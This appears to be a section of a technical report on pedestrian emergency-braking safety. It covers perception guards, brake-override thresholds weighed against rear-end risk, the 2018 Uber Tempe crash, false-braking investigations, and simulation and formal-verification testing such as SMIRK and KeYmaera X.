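A guard can sometimes correct the network's output instead of stopping the car. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) did this for a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They collected 5,000 pairs of network estimates and true values in different weather, then trained a second network to predict the range of true values that could correspond to an estimate. The car acts on the riskiest value in that range.

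Suppose the first network estimates that a stopped vehicle is 20 meters ahead in fog, but the true distance could be from 14 to 23 meters. The correction passes 14 meters to the controller. At 10 m/s and with no delay, the required deceleration rises from 2.5 to 3.6 m/s², so the car brakes harder but doesn't make an emergency stop.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios in CARLA, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With exact positions from the simulator, the car completed all 54 safely. With the network's estimates, it collided or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, but in none of the other nine. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8 percent.

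The correction rescued 6 of 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 of 15 with another and all 15 with the third. All three controllers used the same speed control and differed only in steering, which suggests that lane-keeping accounts for much of the difference. The 33 rescues should therefore not all be counted as better braking.

The researchers prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the true value always lies within the predicted range and the controller meets certain conditions. On new data, the true value lay within that range 91.2 percent of the time, and the researchers traced all 12 remaining failures to cases where it fell outside.

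None of the scenarios included a pedestrian. If the detector misses a pedestrian and reports nothing, the method has no estimate to correct. The riskiest possibility would be that someone is standing just ahead, but a car that always acted on that possibility could not drive.

### Asking a driving model to reconsider

*GUARDAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that corrects driving models whose answers are words, such as "stop" or "turn right". The guard turns detected objects into simple statements, for example that a cyclist ahead is approaching. Written rules then determine which actions are acceptable, taking the last four time steps into account. If the model's answer is not an acceptable action, the guard adds a reminder to the model's instructions and runs it again, though the new answer can still be unsafe.

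Zhang and colleagues compared GuardAD with forcing a cautious action, such as a stop, whenever the model broke a rule. They tested both on a set of recorded accidents and used another language model to judge whether each answer would have led to an accident. The accident rate for the driving model DriveLM was 64 percent without a guard, 36 percent with GuardAD and 29 percent with the forced action. But forcing the action reduced the driving performance score from 42 to 38, while GuardAD raised it to 52.

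The researchers also tested DriveLM on recordings of a person driving through a simulated scene in which a pedestrian rushed into the lane. They counted a collision if the system did not call for a stop during the last 2.5 seconds before the recorded time of impact. They counted collisions in 13 of 20 trials (65 percent) without GuardAD and 8 of 20 (40 percent) with it.

The standard error of this 25-point difference is

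√(0.65 × 0.35/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) = 0.153

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a reduction of 55 points to an increase of 5. If GuardAD had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would occur about one time in five. These calculations assume that the two sets of trials are independent, but both versions may have received the same recordings. If they did, and GuardAD corrected five trials and spoiled none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. An experiment would need about 60 independent trials per condition to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true difference of the observed size.

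The scoring rule is a bigger problem than the sample size, because it counts a stop command as a success even if the command comes too late to prevent the collision. DriveLM with GuardAD took an average of 1.77 seconds per answer on a powerful server. If it started with an image from 2.5 seconds before impact, its answer would come 0.73 seconds before impact. The example car needs 1.1 seconds to stop from 30 km/h. The human driver hit the pedestrian in 35 percent of trials, but that figure counts collisions in the simulator and is not comparable with GuardAD's 40 percent.

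In a separate closed-loop test in CARLA, GuardAD raised the share of routes that DriveLM completed successfully from 8.5 to 12.3 percent. That is a large relative improvement, but the car still failed on almost nine routes out of ten.

### What each kind of guard can catch

None of these studies measured how often a guard prevents a collision with a pedestrian when the car brakes on the guard's command, so the table compares the methods by how they work.

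| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty monitor | heavy rain or a scene unlike the training data | a missed pedestrian in a familiar scene | unfamiliar images are the ones that cause errors |
| Missed-detection monitor | scenes like those in which the detector has missed people before | new kinds of failure | past misses resemble future ones |
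| Detector agreement | an error that one detector makes alone | a pedestrian whom every detector misses, or whom the majority outvotes | the detectors make different errors |
| Collision predictor | a dangerous approach or plan | a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the software's data | positions are accurate, or training collisions resemble real ones |
| Perception correction | a wrong distance or lane position | an object for which there is no estimate | the true value lies within the predicted range |
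| Rule check with a second answer | a proposed action that breaks a written rule | an undetected pedestrian, or a second unsafe answer | detection is correct and there is time to run the model again |

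## Deciding when the hard-brake override should fire

A guard's monitor produces a score or an alarm, and an engineer has to choose how strong that evidence must be before the car brakes hard. This choice trades off the risk of hitting a pedestrian against the risk that needless hard braking causes a rear-end collision.

### Weighing the two harms

Let p be the probability that a pedestrian really is in the car's way. B is the harm that hard braking would prevent if so, and F is the harm it risks through a collision from behind. The traffic behind faces that risk whether or not the pedestrian exists, so hard braking lowers the expected harm when

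pB > F, or p > F/B

The best threshold is therefore the ratio F/B. For B, Porav and Newman's formula gives a pedestrian's risk of death or severe injury at each speed. For F, suppose a driver follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake at 7.5 m/s². From 50 km/h, the follower hits the front car at about 37 km/h. Suppose also that such a collision kills or severely injures someone 0.5 percent of the time, and that this risk grows with the square of the impact speed. With a two-second gap, an attentive driver stops in time, but some drivers are distracted, so the table uses a tenth of the risk for a one-second gap. Both risk figures for the follower are illustrative.

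| Situation | Pedestrian's risk that braking removes (B) | Threshold, car 1 s behind | Threshold, car 2 s behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, braking avoids the collision | 1.5% | 20% | 2% |
| 50 km/h, braking avoids the collision | 8.3% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 70 km/h, braking avoids the collision | 35% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 50 km/h, pedestrian appears at 10 m | 3.4% | 15% | 1.5% |

The threshold for firing the override falls as speed rises, because the danger to the pedestrian grows much faster than the danger of a rear-end collision. It rises when braking starts late, because the car then slows only from 50 to 44 km/h before hitting the pedestrian. If the follower were a motorcyclist with ten times the risk, the threshold would rise from 6 to 60 percent.

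A guard with only forward sensors has to use an average value for F. A rear sensor would give a better value, but an error in that sensor could keep the car from braking for a real pedestrian. The rule also gives a tailgater's injury the same weight as a pedestrian's, though an engineer could reasonably give it less. F omits some effects of false braking, such as the chance that an annoyed driver will switch the system off.

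The probability p depends partly on how common pedestrians are, so it is not the same as the detector's confidence score. Suppose an alarm goes off for 90 percent of real pedestrians and in 0.1 percent of checks with nobody there. On a busy street where someone is in the way in one check out of 1,000, an alarm is correct 47 percent of the time, which is above every threshold in the table. On an empty country road where someone is in the way in one check out of a million, an alarm is correct 0.09 percent of the time, which is below every threshold. A car that relies too heavily on these averages will ignore the rare person who does cross the country road.

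### Repeating the decision ten times a second

A car that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1 in 10,000 checks raises a false alarm and every alarm triggers the brakes, the car will brake unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour on average.

The usual remedy is to brake only after three alarms in a row. But a shadow that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next, so false alarms tend to occur in clusters. If errors in successive images were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 28 million hours. Suppose instead that each false alarm has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The 3.6 false alarms an hour then arrive in clusters of five on average, so a car that brakes at the first alarm brakes needlessly 0.72 times an hour. Since 64 percent of the clusters contain at least three alarms, requiring three in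 a row reduces this only to 0.46 times an hour, or about once every two hours.

Confirmation doesn't help when the error is constant, because every scan puts the object in the same wrong place. In November 2026, the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their radar software could lose its settings and assume that the radar was mounted too far to the left. According to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*, the trucks could then brake for stationary or slow objects in the next lane.

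Waiting for the third alarm adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 meters. A car that would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian hits them at 23 km/h. Pan and colleagues accepted a similar delay in their corridor guard.

The delay does no harm if the car has time to spare. If the detector first reports a pedestrian 40 meters ahead, a car at 50 km/h has about 1.4 seconds before it must act, which is enough time to confirm the detection. A second sensor with different weaknesses can also confirm an alarm without waiting, as long as the car doesn't ignore a pedestrian whom only one sensor detects.

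### Full, gentle and staged braking

Waiting until the last moment and then braking fully gives the car the most time to observe. At 50 km/h, the example car can wait to brake until a pedestrian is 20 meters away. But this leaves no margin for error, and if the road allows only 5 m/s² of braking, the car hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h.

If the car brakes gently instead, at 2.5 m/s², it has to start about 45 meters away. This is easier on the traffic behind and leaves stronger braking in reserve. But the pedestrian is then more than 3 seconds away, and someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers over 4 meters in that time. The car would slow down for many people who would have been out of its way by the time it reached them.

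Staged braking combines the two. The car might brake at 2 m/s² for one second while it confirms the detection. If the alarm is false, it has lost only 7 km/h. If the pedestrian is real, the car needs 9.4 meters of full braking instead of 12.9. The brake lights have also given the driver behind a second's warning. If that driver follows one second behind and brakes fully 1.5 seconds after the lights come on, they stop with about 2.5 meters to spare. If the car had braked fully at once, they would have hit it at 37 km/h.

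Each stage needs its own threshold, which can be much lower for gentle braking because F is much smaller. If a pedestrian appears 10 meters ahead, there is no time to brake in stages, so the override must be able to go straight to full braking.

*How to Brake?*, the 2025 study of learned emergency braking, shows how much the traffic behind can matter. It simulates three vehicles in a row at 65 to 79 km/h with gaps of 5 to 10 meters. The first makes an emergency stop, and the software controls how the middle one brakes. When the middle vehicle braked fully, 94 percent of 10,000 scenarios ended in a collision. The best constant deceleration reduced this to 85 percent, and a learned controller with a fallback reduced it to about 59 percent. Average harm, calculated from the square of the impact speed, fell from 33.6 to 9.9 and then to about 5.7.

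The fallback uses either the learned controller or the best constant deceleration, whichever is predicted to cause less harm. The researchers tested it with a network whose training they had cut short. On its own, this network caused more harm than constant braking (12.2 against 9.9), but with the fallback, harm fell to 7.4.

These results don't carry over directly to pedestrians. The gaps were only a quarter to half a second long, the middle vehicle had stronger brakes than the one behind, and the vehicles shared their positions and braking ability by radio. The vehicle in front also kept moving as it braked, which left extra distance for stopping. In one scenario, a learned controller accelerated before braking, which would be indefensible with a person ahead.

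### Releasing the brake, and when stopping is unsafe

If the car releases the brakes as soon as the detector loses the pedestrian, a miss in a single image can interrupt an emergency stop. The release threshold should therefore be lower than the trigger threshold. For example, the car might start braking when p exceeds 6 percent and release only after p has stayed below 1 percent for half a second. This also makes false braking last longer, and each extra tenth of a second at 7.5 m/s² takes another 2.7 km/h off the car's speed.

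The driver may also need to cancel the braking. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler about false braking in its trucks, asks what conditions end each stage, whether the system can hold the brakes after a complete stop, and whether drivers must first lift their foot from the accelerator to override it. The last question matters because a foot already on the accelerator doesn't show that the driver has seen the hazard and decided to continue.

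The override can fail without anyone noticing, because it does nothing in normal driving. To help detect such failures, the guard can send the brake unit a regular signal that it is working. If the signal stops, a driver-assistance system can warn the driver, and a driverless car can slow down and end its trip. Braking hard whenever the signal is lost would cause an emergency stop even if the only fault were a loose cable. If the guard fails after hard braking has begun, however, the brake unit should complete the stop, since a pedestrian may be just ahead.

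A stopped car can itself be a hazard, for example on a railway crossing or in a fast lane at night. In such places, the car should move on once the way is clear. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), a review of the robotaxi company Cruise, concluded that the risk from a stranded car depended heavily on where it stood and whether its hazard lights made it visible. None of the cases reviewed led to a crash or injury.

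After a collision, moving can be more dangerous than staying still. Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Recalls Nearly 1,200 Robotaxis to Close U.S. Probe* (2024) reports that in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit, then dragged her 20 feet (6 meters). A car that may have hit someone should stay still until it or a person can locate the victim.

### The Tempe crash

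On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

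| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown | stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | bicycle | stationary, then traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
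| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | suppression ends; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software discarded her past positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

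Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually. In terms of the cost rule, this design amounts to treating B as small, on the assumption that the operator would brake. She had been looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

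Removing the delay alone might not have helped much. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching the 7 m/s² limit would have taken 1.4 seconds. The car was about 22 meters from the pedestrian when the delay began. Braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates leave out any delay in the brakes themselves.

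The Volvo had its own pedestrian AEB, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its AEB, which would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going 43 to 44 mph when the AEB would have acted, at the top of the system's stated speed range. But in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially.

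When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's AEB on, moved its own radars to another frequency and set priorities between the two systems' brake commands. Its software now kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, and the car would brake hard even if braking could only reduce the impact speed. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false braking at 45 mph.

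Uber had some reason to worry about false braking. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars in 25 of their 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though the NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed unnecessary braking.

### What complaints about false braking can show

Most of the public evidence on false braking comes from defect investigations, but these mainly count complaints. To calculate a rate, an investigator needs the number of false activations and the distance or time driven.

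NHTSA opened its inquiry into Freightliner trucks in May 2023, when it had 18 complaints and no reported crashes. By October 2025, NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) listed 347 reports for about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks, including 24 that involved a crash, 13 that alleged an injury and one with a fatality. Only 32 of the reports were consumer complaints; most of the others came from the manufacturer, Daimler.

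That is about 1.4 reports per 1,000 trucks, but it isn't a false-braking rate, because drivers may not report every false activation and some reports may describe justified braking. If drivers reported only one false activation in 100, there would have been about 35,000 false activations. Daimler says the vast majority are very brief and slow the truck by 5 mph, though Land Line reports that some trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. The inquiry was still active in November 2026.

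In the inquiry, three versions of Daimler's own braking system had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same models and years with another system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate. Differences in how fleets report problems could explain part of this gap, but the comparison suggests that the system's design matters.

Complaints are also hard to verify. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints about Honda's CR-V and Accord, of which 31 alleged a crash. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits.

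Publicity can change the number of complaints even if the cars behave the same. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* notes that complaints about Teslas slowing unexpectedly rose after the company stopped using radar in 2021, and also after news of a recall for false braking. It attributes the slowdowns to cruise control and other driver-assistance functions, not AEB. After software updates, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the inquiry into 695,000 cars in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. The updates probably helped, but owners may also have become less inclined to complain.

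For its Cruise investigation, NHTSA used recorded data instead of complaints. It analyzed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. But the agency selected the events by measures such as deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, so the 7,632 events include justified stops. Cruise said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but it recalled its software because the cars could brake unexpectedly when they misjudged the path of someone following closely.

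In its letter to Daimler, NHTSA requests any required false-positive rate, along with the speed, duration and strength of the recorded braking events linked to each report. To measure the actual rate from these records, reviewers would also need records of unreported braking events, sensor data showing whether each braking event was justified, and the distance the trucks had driven.

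## Testing the braking system in simulation

A simulator provides the records that complaint files lack, and it lets testers stage situations too dangerous for a track. Testing the whole braking system requires closed-loop runs, in which a late detection leaves the car less room to stop.

### Counting preventable collisions

A basic test has five steps:

1. Write down the operational design domain as a set of ranges, covering speed, light, weather, road type and the ways pedestrians move.
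2. Draw scenarios from those ranges. Some should put a pedestrian on a collision course, and others should include people who stay out of the way.
3. Run each scenario with the braking system on.
4. Repeat it with no braking.
5. Repeat it with ideal braking, meaning full braking from the moment the pedestrian first becomes visible.

The last two runs show what the scenario can reveal about the system.

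| With no braking | With ideal braking | What the scenario tests |
|---|---|---|
| no contact | no contact | whether the car brakes unnecessarily |
| contact | no contact | whether the system prevents the collision |
| contact | contact | how much the system reduces the impact speed |

Suppose a car would hit the pedestrian in 400 of 1,000 scenarios without braking and in 100 with ideal braking. If the system under test has those 100 collisions and 30 more, it failed to prevent 30 of 300 preventable collisions, or 10 percent. Its overall collision rate is 13 percent. A tester could halve the overall rate by adding 1,000 scenarios with nobody in the road, but this would not change the 10 percent failure rate.

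Whether a collision counts as unavoidable depends on when ideal braking begins. Pan and colleagues, who tested the Munich guard, started it when the target entered the car's path. Hitting a person who had stood in plain view on the sidewalk before stepping out could therefore count as unavoidable. Starting at first visibility sets a higher standard, which no real car could meet without braking for everyone on the sidewalk, so both results are worth reporting. Neither starting point shows whether the car was approaching too fast. To test that, the tester has to repeat the scenario at a lower speed.

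In *CarlaNCAP*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) recreated Euro NCAP test scenarios in the CARLA simulator and calculated a deadline for braking, the last moment at which braking at 7.72 m/s² would still avoid the collision. In one scenario, an adult walks out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h while the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h. A collision counted as avoided if the detector found the pedestrian in at least three images in a row, early enough for the car to brake by the deadline.

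The car's own camera detected the pedestrian in time in 66 percent of the runs. At 55 km/h, it detected the pedestrian too late. With the same detector, two of the 12 cameras mounted on nearby lamp posts and traffic lights succeeded in every run. This suggests that the parked vehicles caused most of the failures, and that a car relying on its own sensors might have been unable to prevent some of these collisions at that speed. However, Gamerdinger and colleagues calculated the outcomes from the detections instead of simulating the braking in a closed loop, and they assumed that the brakes would work perfectly.

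### SMIRK's detector tests

SMIRK, the open pedestrian AEB system from 2022 described at the start, is a good worked example because Borg and colleagues published its requirements, test data and results. They deliberately kept its operational design domain small, with no other traffic and a single pedestrian who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The detector was tested separately before the braking. Eight simulated people each went through 616 scenarios in front of a stationary car, moving at 1 to 4 m/s from starting distances of 10 to 100 meters. Plain shapes, such as cones and pyramids, represented objects that should not trigger braking.

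A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered. This is a strict test for people far away. If a child is 4 pixels wide in the image and the box is 2 pixels too far to one side, the shared area is only a third of the total. The detection then counts as false, even though the detector found the child and braking would be correct.

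An independent team ran the final test on 208,884 images. The table shows its results for the detector alone and with the anomaly detector, the network that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
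| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image runs with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also met its requirements for position error and processing time. Its largest position error was 13 centimeters, against a limit of 50, and the slowest image in the later braking tests took 52 milliseconds to process, against a limit of 100.

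The independent team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but it checked the last row of the table against a limit of 3 percent, while the written requirement allows only 1 percent. Under the 1 percent limit, neither version meets all the requirements, because the detector alone reports too many false pedestrians and adding the anomaly detector causes too many repeated misses.

The misses were also uneven across pedestrians, which the averages don't show. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 meters of the car. Of these, 2,546 were in images of men, and the only man in the verification data was a construction worker. Another 203 were of the child and 13 of the woman. If the three pedestrians appeared equally often at close range, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9 percent of his images within 50 meters, above the 7 percent limit. None of the three people in the training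 images wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector may have treated the worker's clothes as a sign of an unfamiliar object.

### SMIRK's braking tests

For the closed-loop tests, the team listed ranges for the pedestrian's appearance, starting position, speed and direction, and for the car's speed. These ranges allow 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 scenarios that together cover every pair of conditions, and set the distances and speeds so that the car would hit the pedestrian unless it braked. Another 13 scenarios put a plain shape in the car's path.

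SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 collisions. It never braked for a shape. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 percent in each number, and SMIRK passed again.

The test specification counts a pedestrian scenario as a pass if SMIRK starts emergency braking, whether or not the car stops in time, so the two collisions also counted as passes. The team did not measure a run with ideal braking, but the formulas from earlier in this report give a rough estimate of how it would have performed, assuming a deceleration of 7.5 m/s².

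In one collision, the car was traveling at 11 m/s when a pedestrian started walking diagonally toward it from 15 meters away. SMIRK slowed the car to 3.1 m/s before contact. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car in about 8 meters, so this collision looks preventable.

In the other case, the car was traveling at 16 m/s when a woman started running toward it from 20 meters away. Immediate full braking would not have prevented the collision, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 17 km/h. With SMIRK, the car hit her at 58 km/h, almost its initial speed. By Porav and Newman's formula, the higher impact speed raises her risk of death or severe injury from 0.5 to 15 percent. SMIRK's recorded delay was zero in both cases, but that delay is measured from when the radar first reported a time to collision below 4 seconds, so it would not include any lateness in the radar report.

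Every pedestrian in the scenarios was on a collision course, so the tests also do not show whether SMIRK would brake falsely for someone who was about to walk clear of the car.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. SMIRK's combines two methods.

Under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, developers identify what could go wrong and which conditions would trigger it, then change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about during verification and look for unknown ones during validation.

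AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers the neural networks. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, preparing the data, training the network, verifying it and deploying it in the whole system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six stages together require 34 items of evidence.

The following chain shows how the parts connect:

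- **Hazard:** SMIRK might miss a pedestrian.
- **Safety requirement:** It must identify pedestrians of any size when the time to collision is below 4 seconds.
- **Data requirement:** The images must include every type of pedestrian in the domain, at distances from 10 to 100 meters.
- **Test:** The independent team used a child whom the developers had kept out of the training images.
- **Result:** SMIRK found the child in 99.4 percent of the images within 80 meters that contained him.
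- **Known weakness:** A log of errors records that SMIRK often misses children farther away.

An assessor can challenge any step in the argument, such as the result for the child, which comes from a single simulated boy. Because Borg and colleagues published the whole argument, outsiders can also find problems such as the mismatch between 1 and 3 percent.

When SMIRK was built, ISO 21448 was still a draft and ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was in preparation. Both have since been published, so anyone reusing the safety case should check it against them.

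### Searching for scenarios that fail

A set of 25 scenarios can easily miss a dangerous combination. Falsification is a search for a scenario that breaks a stated property, such as "the car always stays more than 5 meters from the obstacle ahead." The search uses a score for how close each run came to breaking the property, which here can be the smallest gap minus 5 meters. A run with a smallest gap of 9 meters scores 4, one with 5.5 meters scores 0.5, and one with 3 meters scores −2, which is a violation. The software keeps changing the scenario to lower the score.

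Engineers already used falsification on conventional control systems when Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, applied it to emergency braking with a neural network. They believe theirs was the first method for complete closed-loop systems with learned parts. Searching the images directly would be hopeless, since a color image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 possible levels. Their method narrows the search first:

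1. It simulates the braking system with a perfect detector, then with one that is always wrong.
2. It keeps the scenarios that are safe with the perfect detector and unsafe with the wrong one.
3. It searches the images that could occur in those scenarios for ones that the real network gets wrong, varying a few features of the picture instead of individual pixels.
4. It runs the full simulation with each error to see whether the car breaks the property.

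If the property is that the car never hits anyone, step 2 selects the preventable collisions. For the example car, a collision with a pedestrian standing 10 meters ahead is preventable at speeds up to 33 km/h, and with one standing 40 meters ahead at speeds up to about 76 km/h. At higher speeds, detection errors can't change whether the car hits the pedestrian, but they can change how hard it hits.

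Dreossi and colleagues tested the method with obstacles ahead of the car rather than pedestrians crossing the road. Borg and colleagues based SMIRK's architecture on a pedestrian system called PeVi. They describe a series of studies by Ben Abdessalem and others, starting in 2016, that searched for failures in PeVi. The studies used evolutionary search algorithms, which create new scenarios by varying the most dangerous ones found so far. One version also identified the conditions in which failures cluster, which helps developers more than a list of single crashes.

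A search can find a failure but can't prove that none exists. The number of failures it finds is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to target situations likely to cause failures. The search may also produce a pedestrian who moves in a way that no person would.

### Generating realistic conflicts

Recorded traffic contains realistic pedestrians but few close calls. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, checked how often the time to collision fell below 5 seconds when a vehicle and a pedestrian met. It did so in only 25 percent of encounters in Argoverse 2, one of the collections of recorded drives used earlier to test detectors. They therefore trained a simulated driver and a simulated pedestrian to behave like people in a conflict, in three stages:

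1. The two learned from 336 real conflicts filmed by drones over city intersections. Every tenth of a second, each chose how to change speed and direction. Training rewarded them for matching the speeds of the real people.
2. They practiced in CARLA, which controlled both until the time to collision fell below 5 seconds. The learned behavior then took over. Training now also penalized collisions and rewarded reaching the destination.
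3. The researchers used the trained pair to generate 198,157 encounters. In all of them, a vehicle turned right while a pedestrian crossed, at one of two intersections. This took 812 hours of computing, mainly because most of the raw runs did not qualify as conflicts.

The generated encounters closely resemble the real ones. The median shortest time to collision is 2.01 seconds in both sets, and pedestrians give way in similar situations. They usually yield if they are moving slowly with a vehicle 3 to 5 meters away, and seldom do if they are walking fast with a vehicle more than 13 meters away. But the real encounters come from the same collection of recordings as the training examples, so the comparison does not show that people at other intersections behave this way.

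To test a braking system, an engineer would replace the simulated driver with the car under test and keep the pedestrian. But the pedestrian has learned to help avoid the collision. If she stops or steps back, the car may pass a test it would have failed with a child who didn't look. The engineer should therefore also run each scenario with a pedestrian who keeps walking.

The method is also limited to movement at the slow speeds of a right turn. The people who judged the realism of the encounters watched them from above, so their ratings don't measure how realistic a pedestrian looks in the car's camera images.

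### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of scenarios. The chance that it passes n independent, randomly drawn scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and after 1,000 it could still be about 0.3 percent. Showing that a car fails in fewer than one conflict in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the developer changes the software after a failure, the count starts again.

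The runs must also be independent. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape in 26 runs, which would give an upper bound of 11 percent on the rate of such false braking. But 13 of those runs were slight variations of the other 13. If we count only the 13 original scenarios, the bound is 21 percent.

The bound applies only to the mix of scenarios the tester drew from. If that mix leaves out rain, a million runs without a failure provide no evidence about braking in rain. A random test can also miss failures in rare conditions that the mix does include. Suppose one scenario in 1,000 has a child running out from behind a van at night, and the car fails in half of those and in no others. A random test of 1,000 scenarios would then have a 61 percent chance of finding no failure at all. To measure performance in that condition, the tester has to run it many times on purpose.

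### A controller that passed 1,000 runs

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) show in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a test can miss a lot even when it finds no failures. They studied simulated highway driving without pedestrians. A neural network received the positions and speeds of its own car and the cars ahead, and chose whether to brake, accelerate or do neither.

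They trained their first network in a simulator where the cars ahead seldom braked hard. When they made the car ahead brake hard and gave the network's car weaker brakes, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. They then trained a second network in traffic where other cars often made emergency stops. Without the weaker brakes, this network's car did not crash in any of 1,000 runs behind a braking car.

The researchers next used formal analysis, which checks a whole range of situations mathematically instead of trying them one at a time. They wrote the cars' motion as equations and used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs, to show that a car can always avoid hitting the one ahead if it keeps to a certain condition. In simplified form, the condition is

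x + v²/(2b) + L < y + u²/(2c)

Here x and v are the position and speed of the car behind, and y and u are those of the car ahead. The car behind can rely on braking at b, the car ahead might brake as hard as c, and L is the length of a car. If both brake, the car behind must stop before it reaches the car ahead. A command is safe if the car behind will still meet this condition when it makes its next decision.

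Another program then searched for every situation in which the second network would choose an unsafe command. It found 11,059 regions of such situations. Simulations started from points in these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard.

This is consistent with the clean test, because its 1,000 runs began from randomly drawn situations, and dangerous ones were evidently rare among them. The 8,713 crashes do not show how often the network would crash on a road, because they came from a deliberate search for crashes.

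The proved condition also works as a runtime guard. When Prebet and colleagues used it to identify and replace the first network's unsafe commands, the network's crashes fell from 996 in 1,000 to none.

An engineer could analyze a pedestrian-braking controller in the same way, as long as the controller receives positions and speeds. The analysis would need a different condition for pedestrians, because people can change direction much faster than cars. This method can't analyze the detector, because the detector has no complete specification.

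### The gap between the simulator and the car

The reliability of a simulated test depends on how accurately it models the sensors, the people and the brakes. In SMIRK's simulator, almost nothing changes between scenarios except what the team added, so the tests never exposed the detector to mailboxes, shadows or road signs. The absence of false braking in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the system would avoid it on a real street. All the pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a much simpler one, so the tests cannot show whether a real radar would detect a small child as reliably as an adult.

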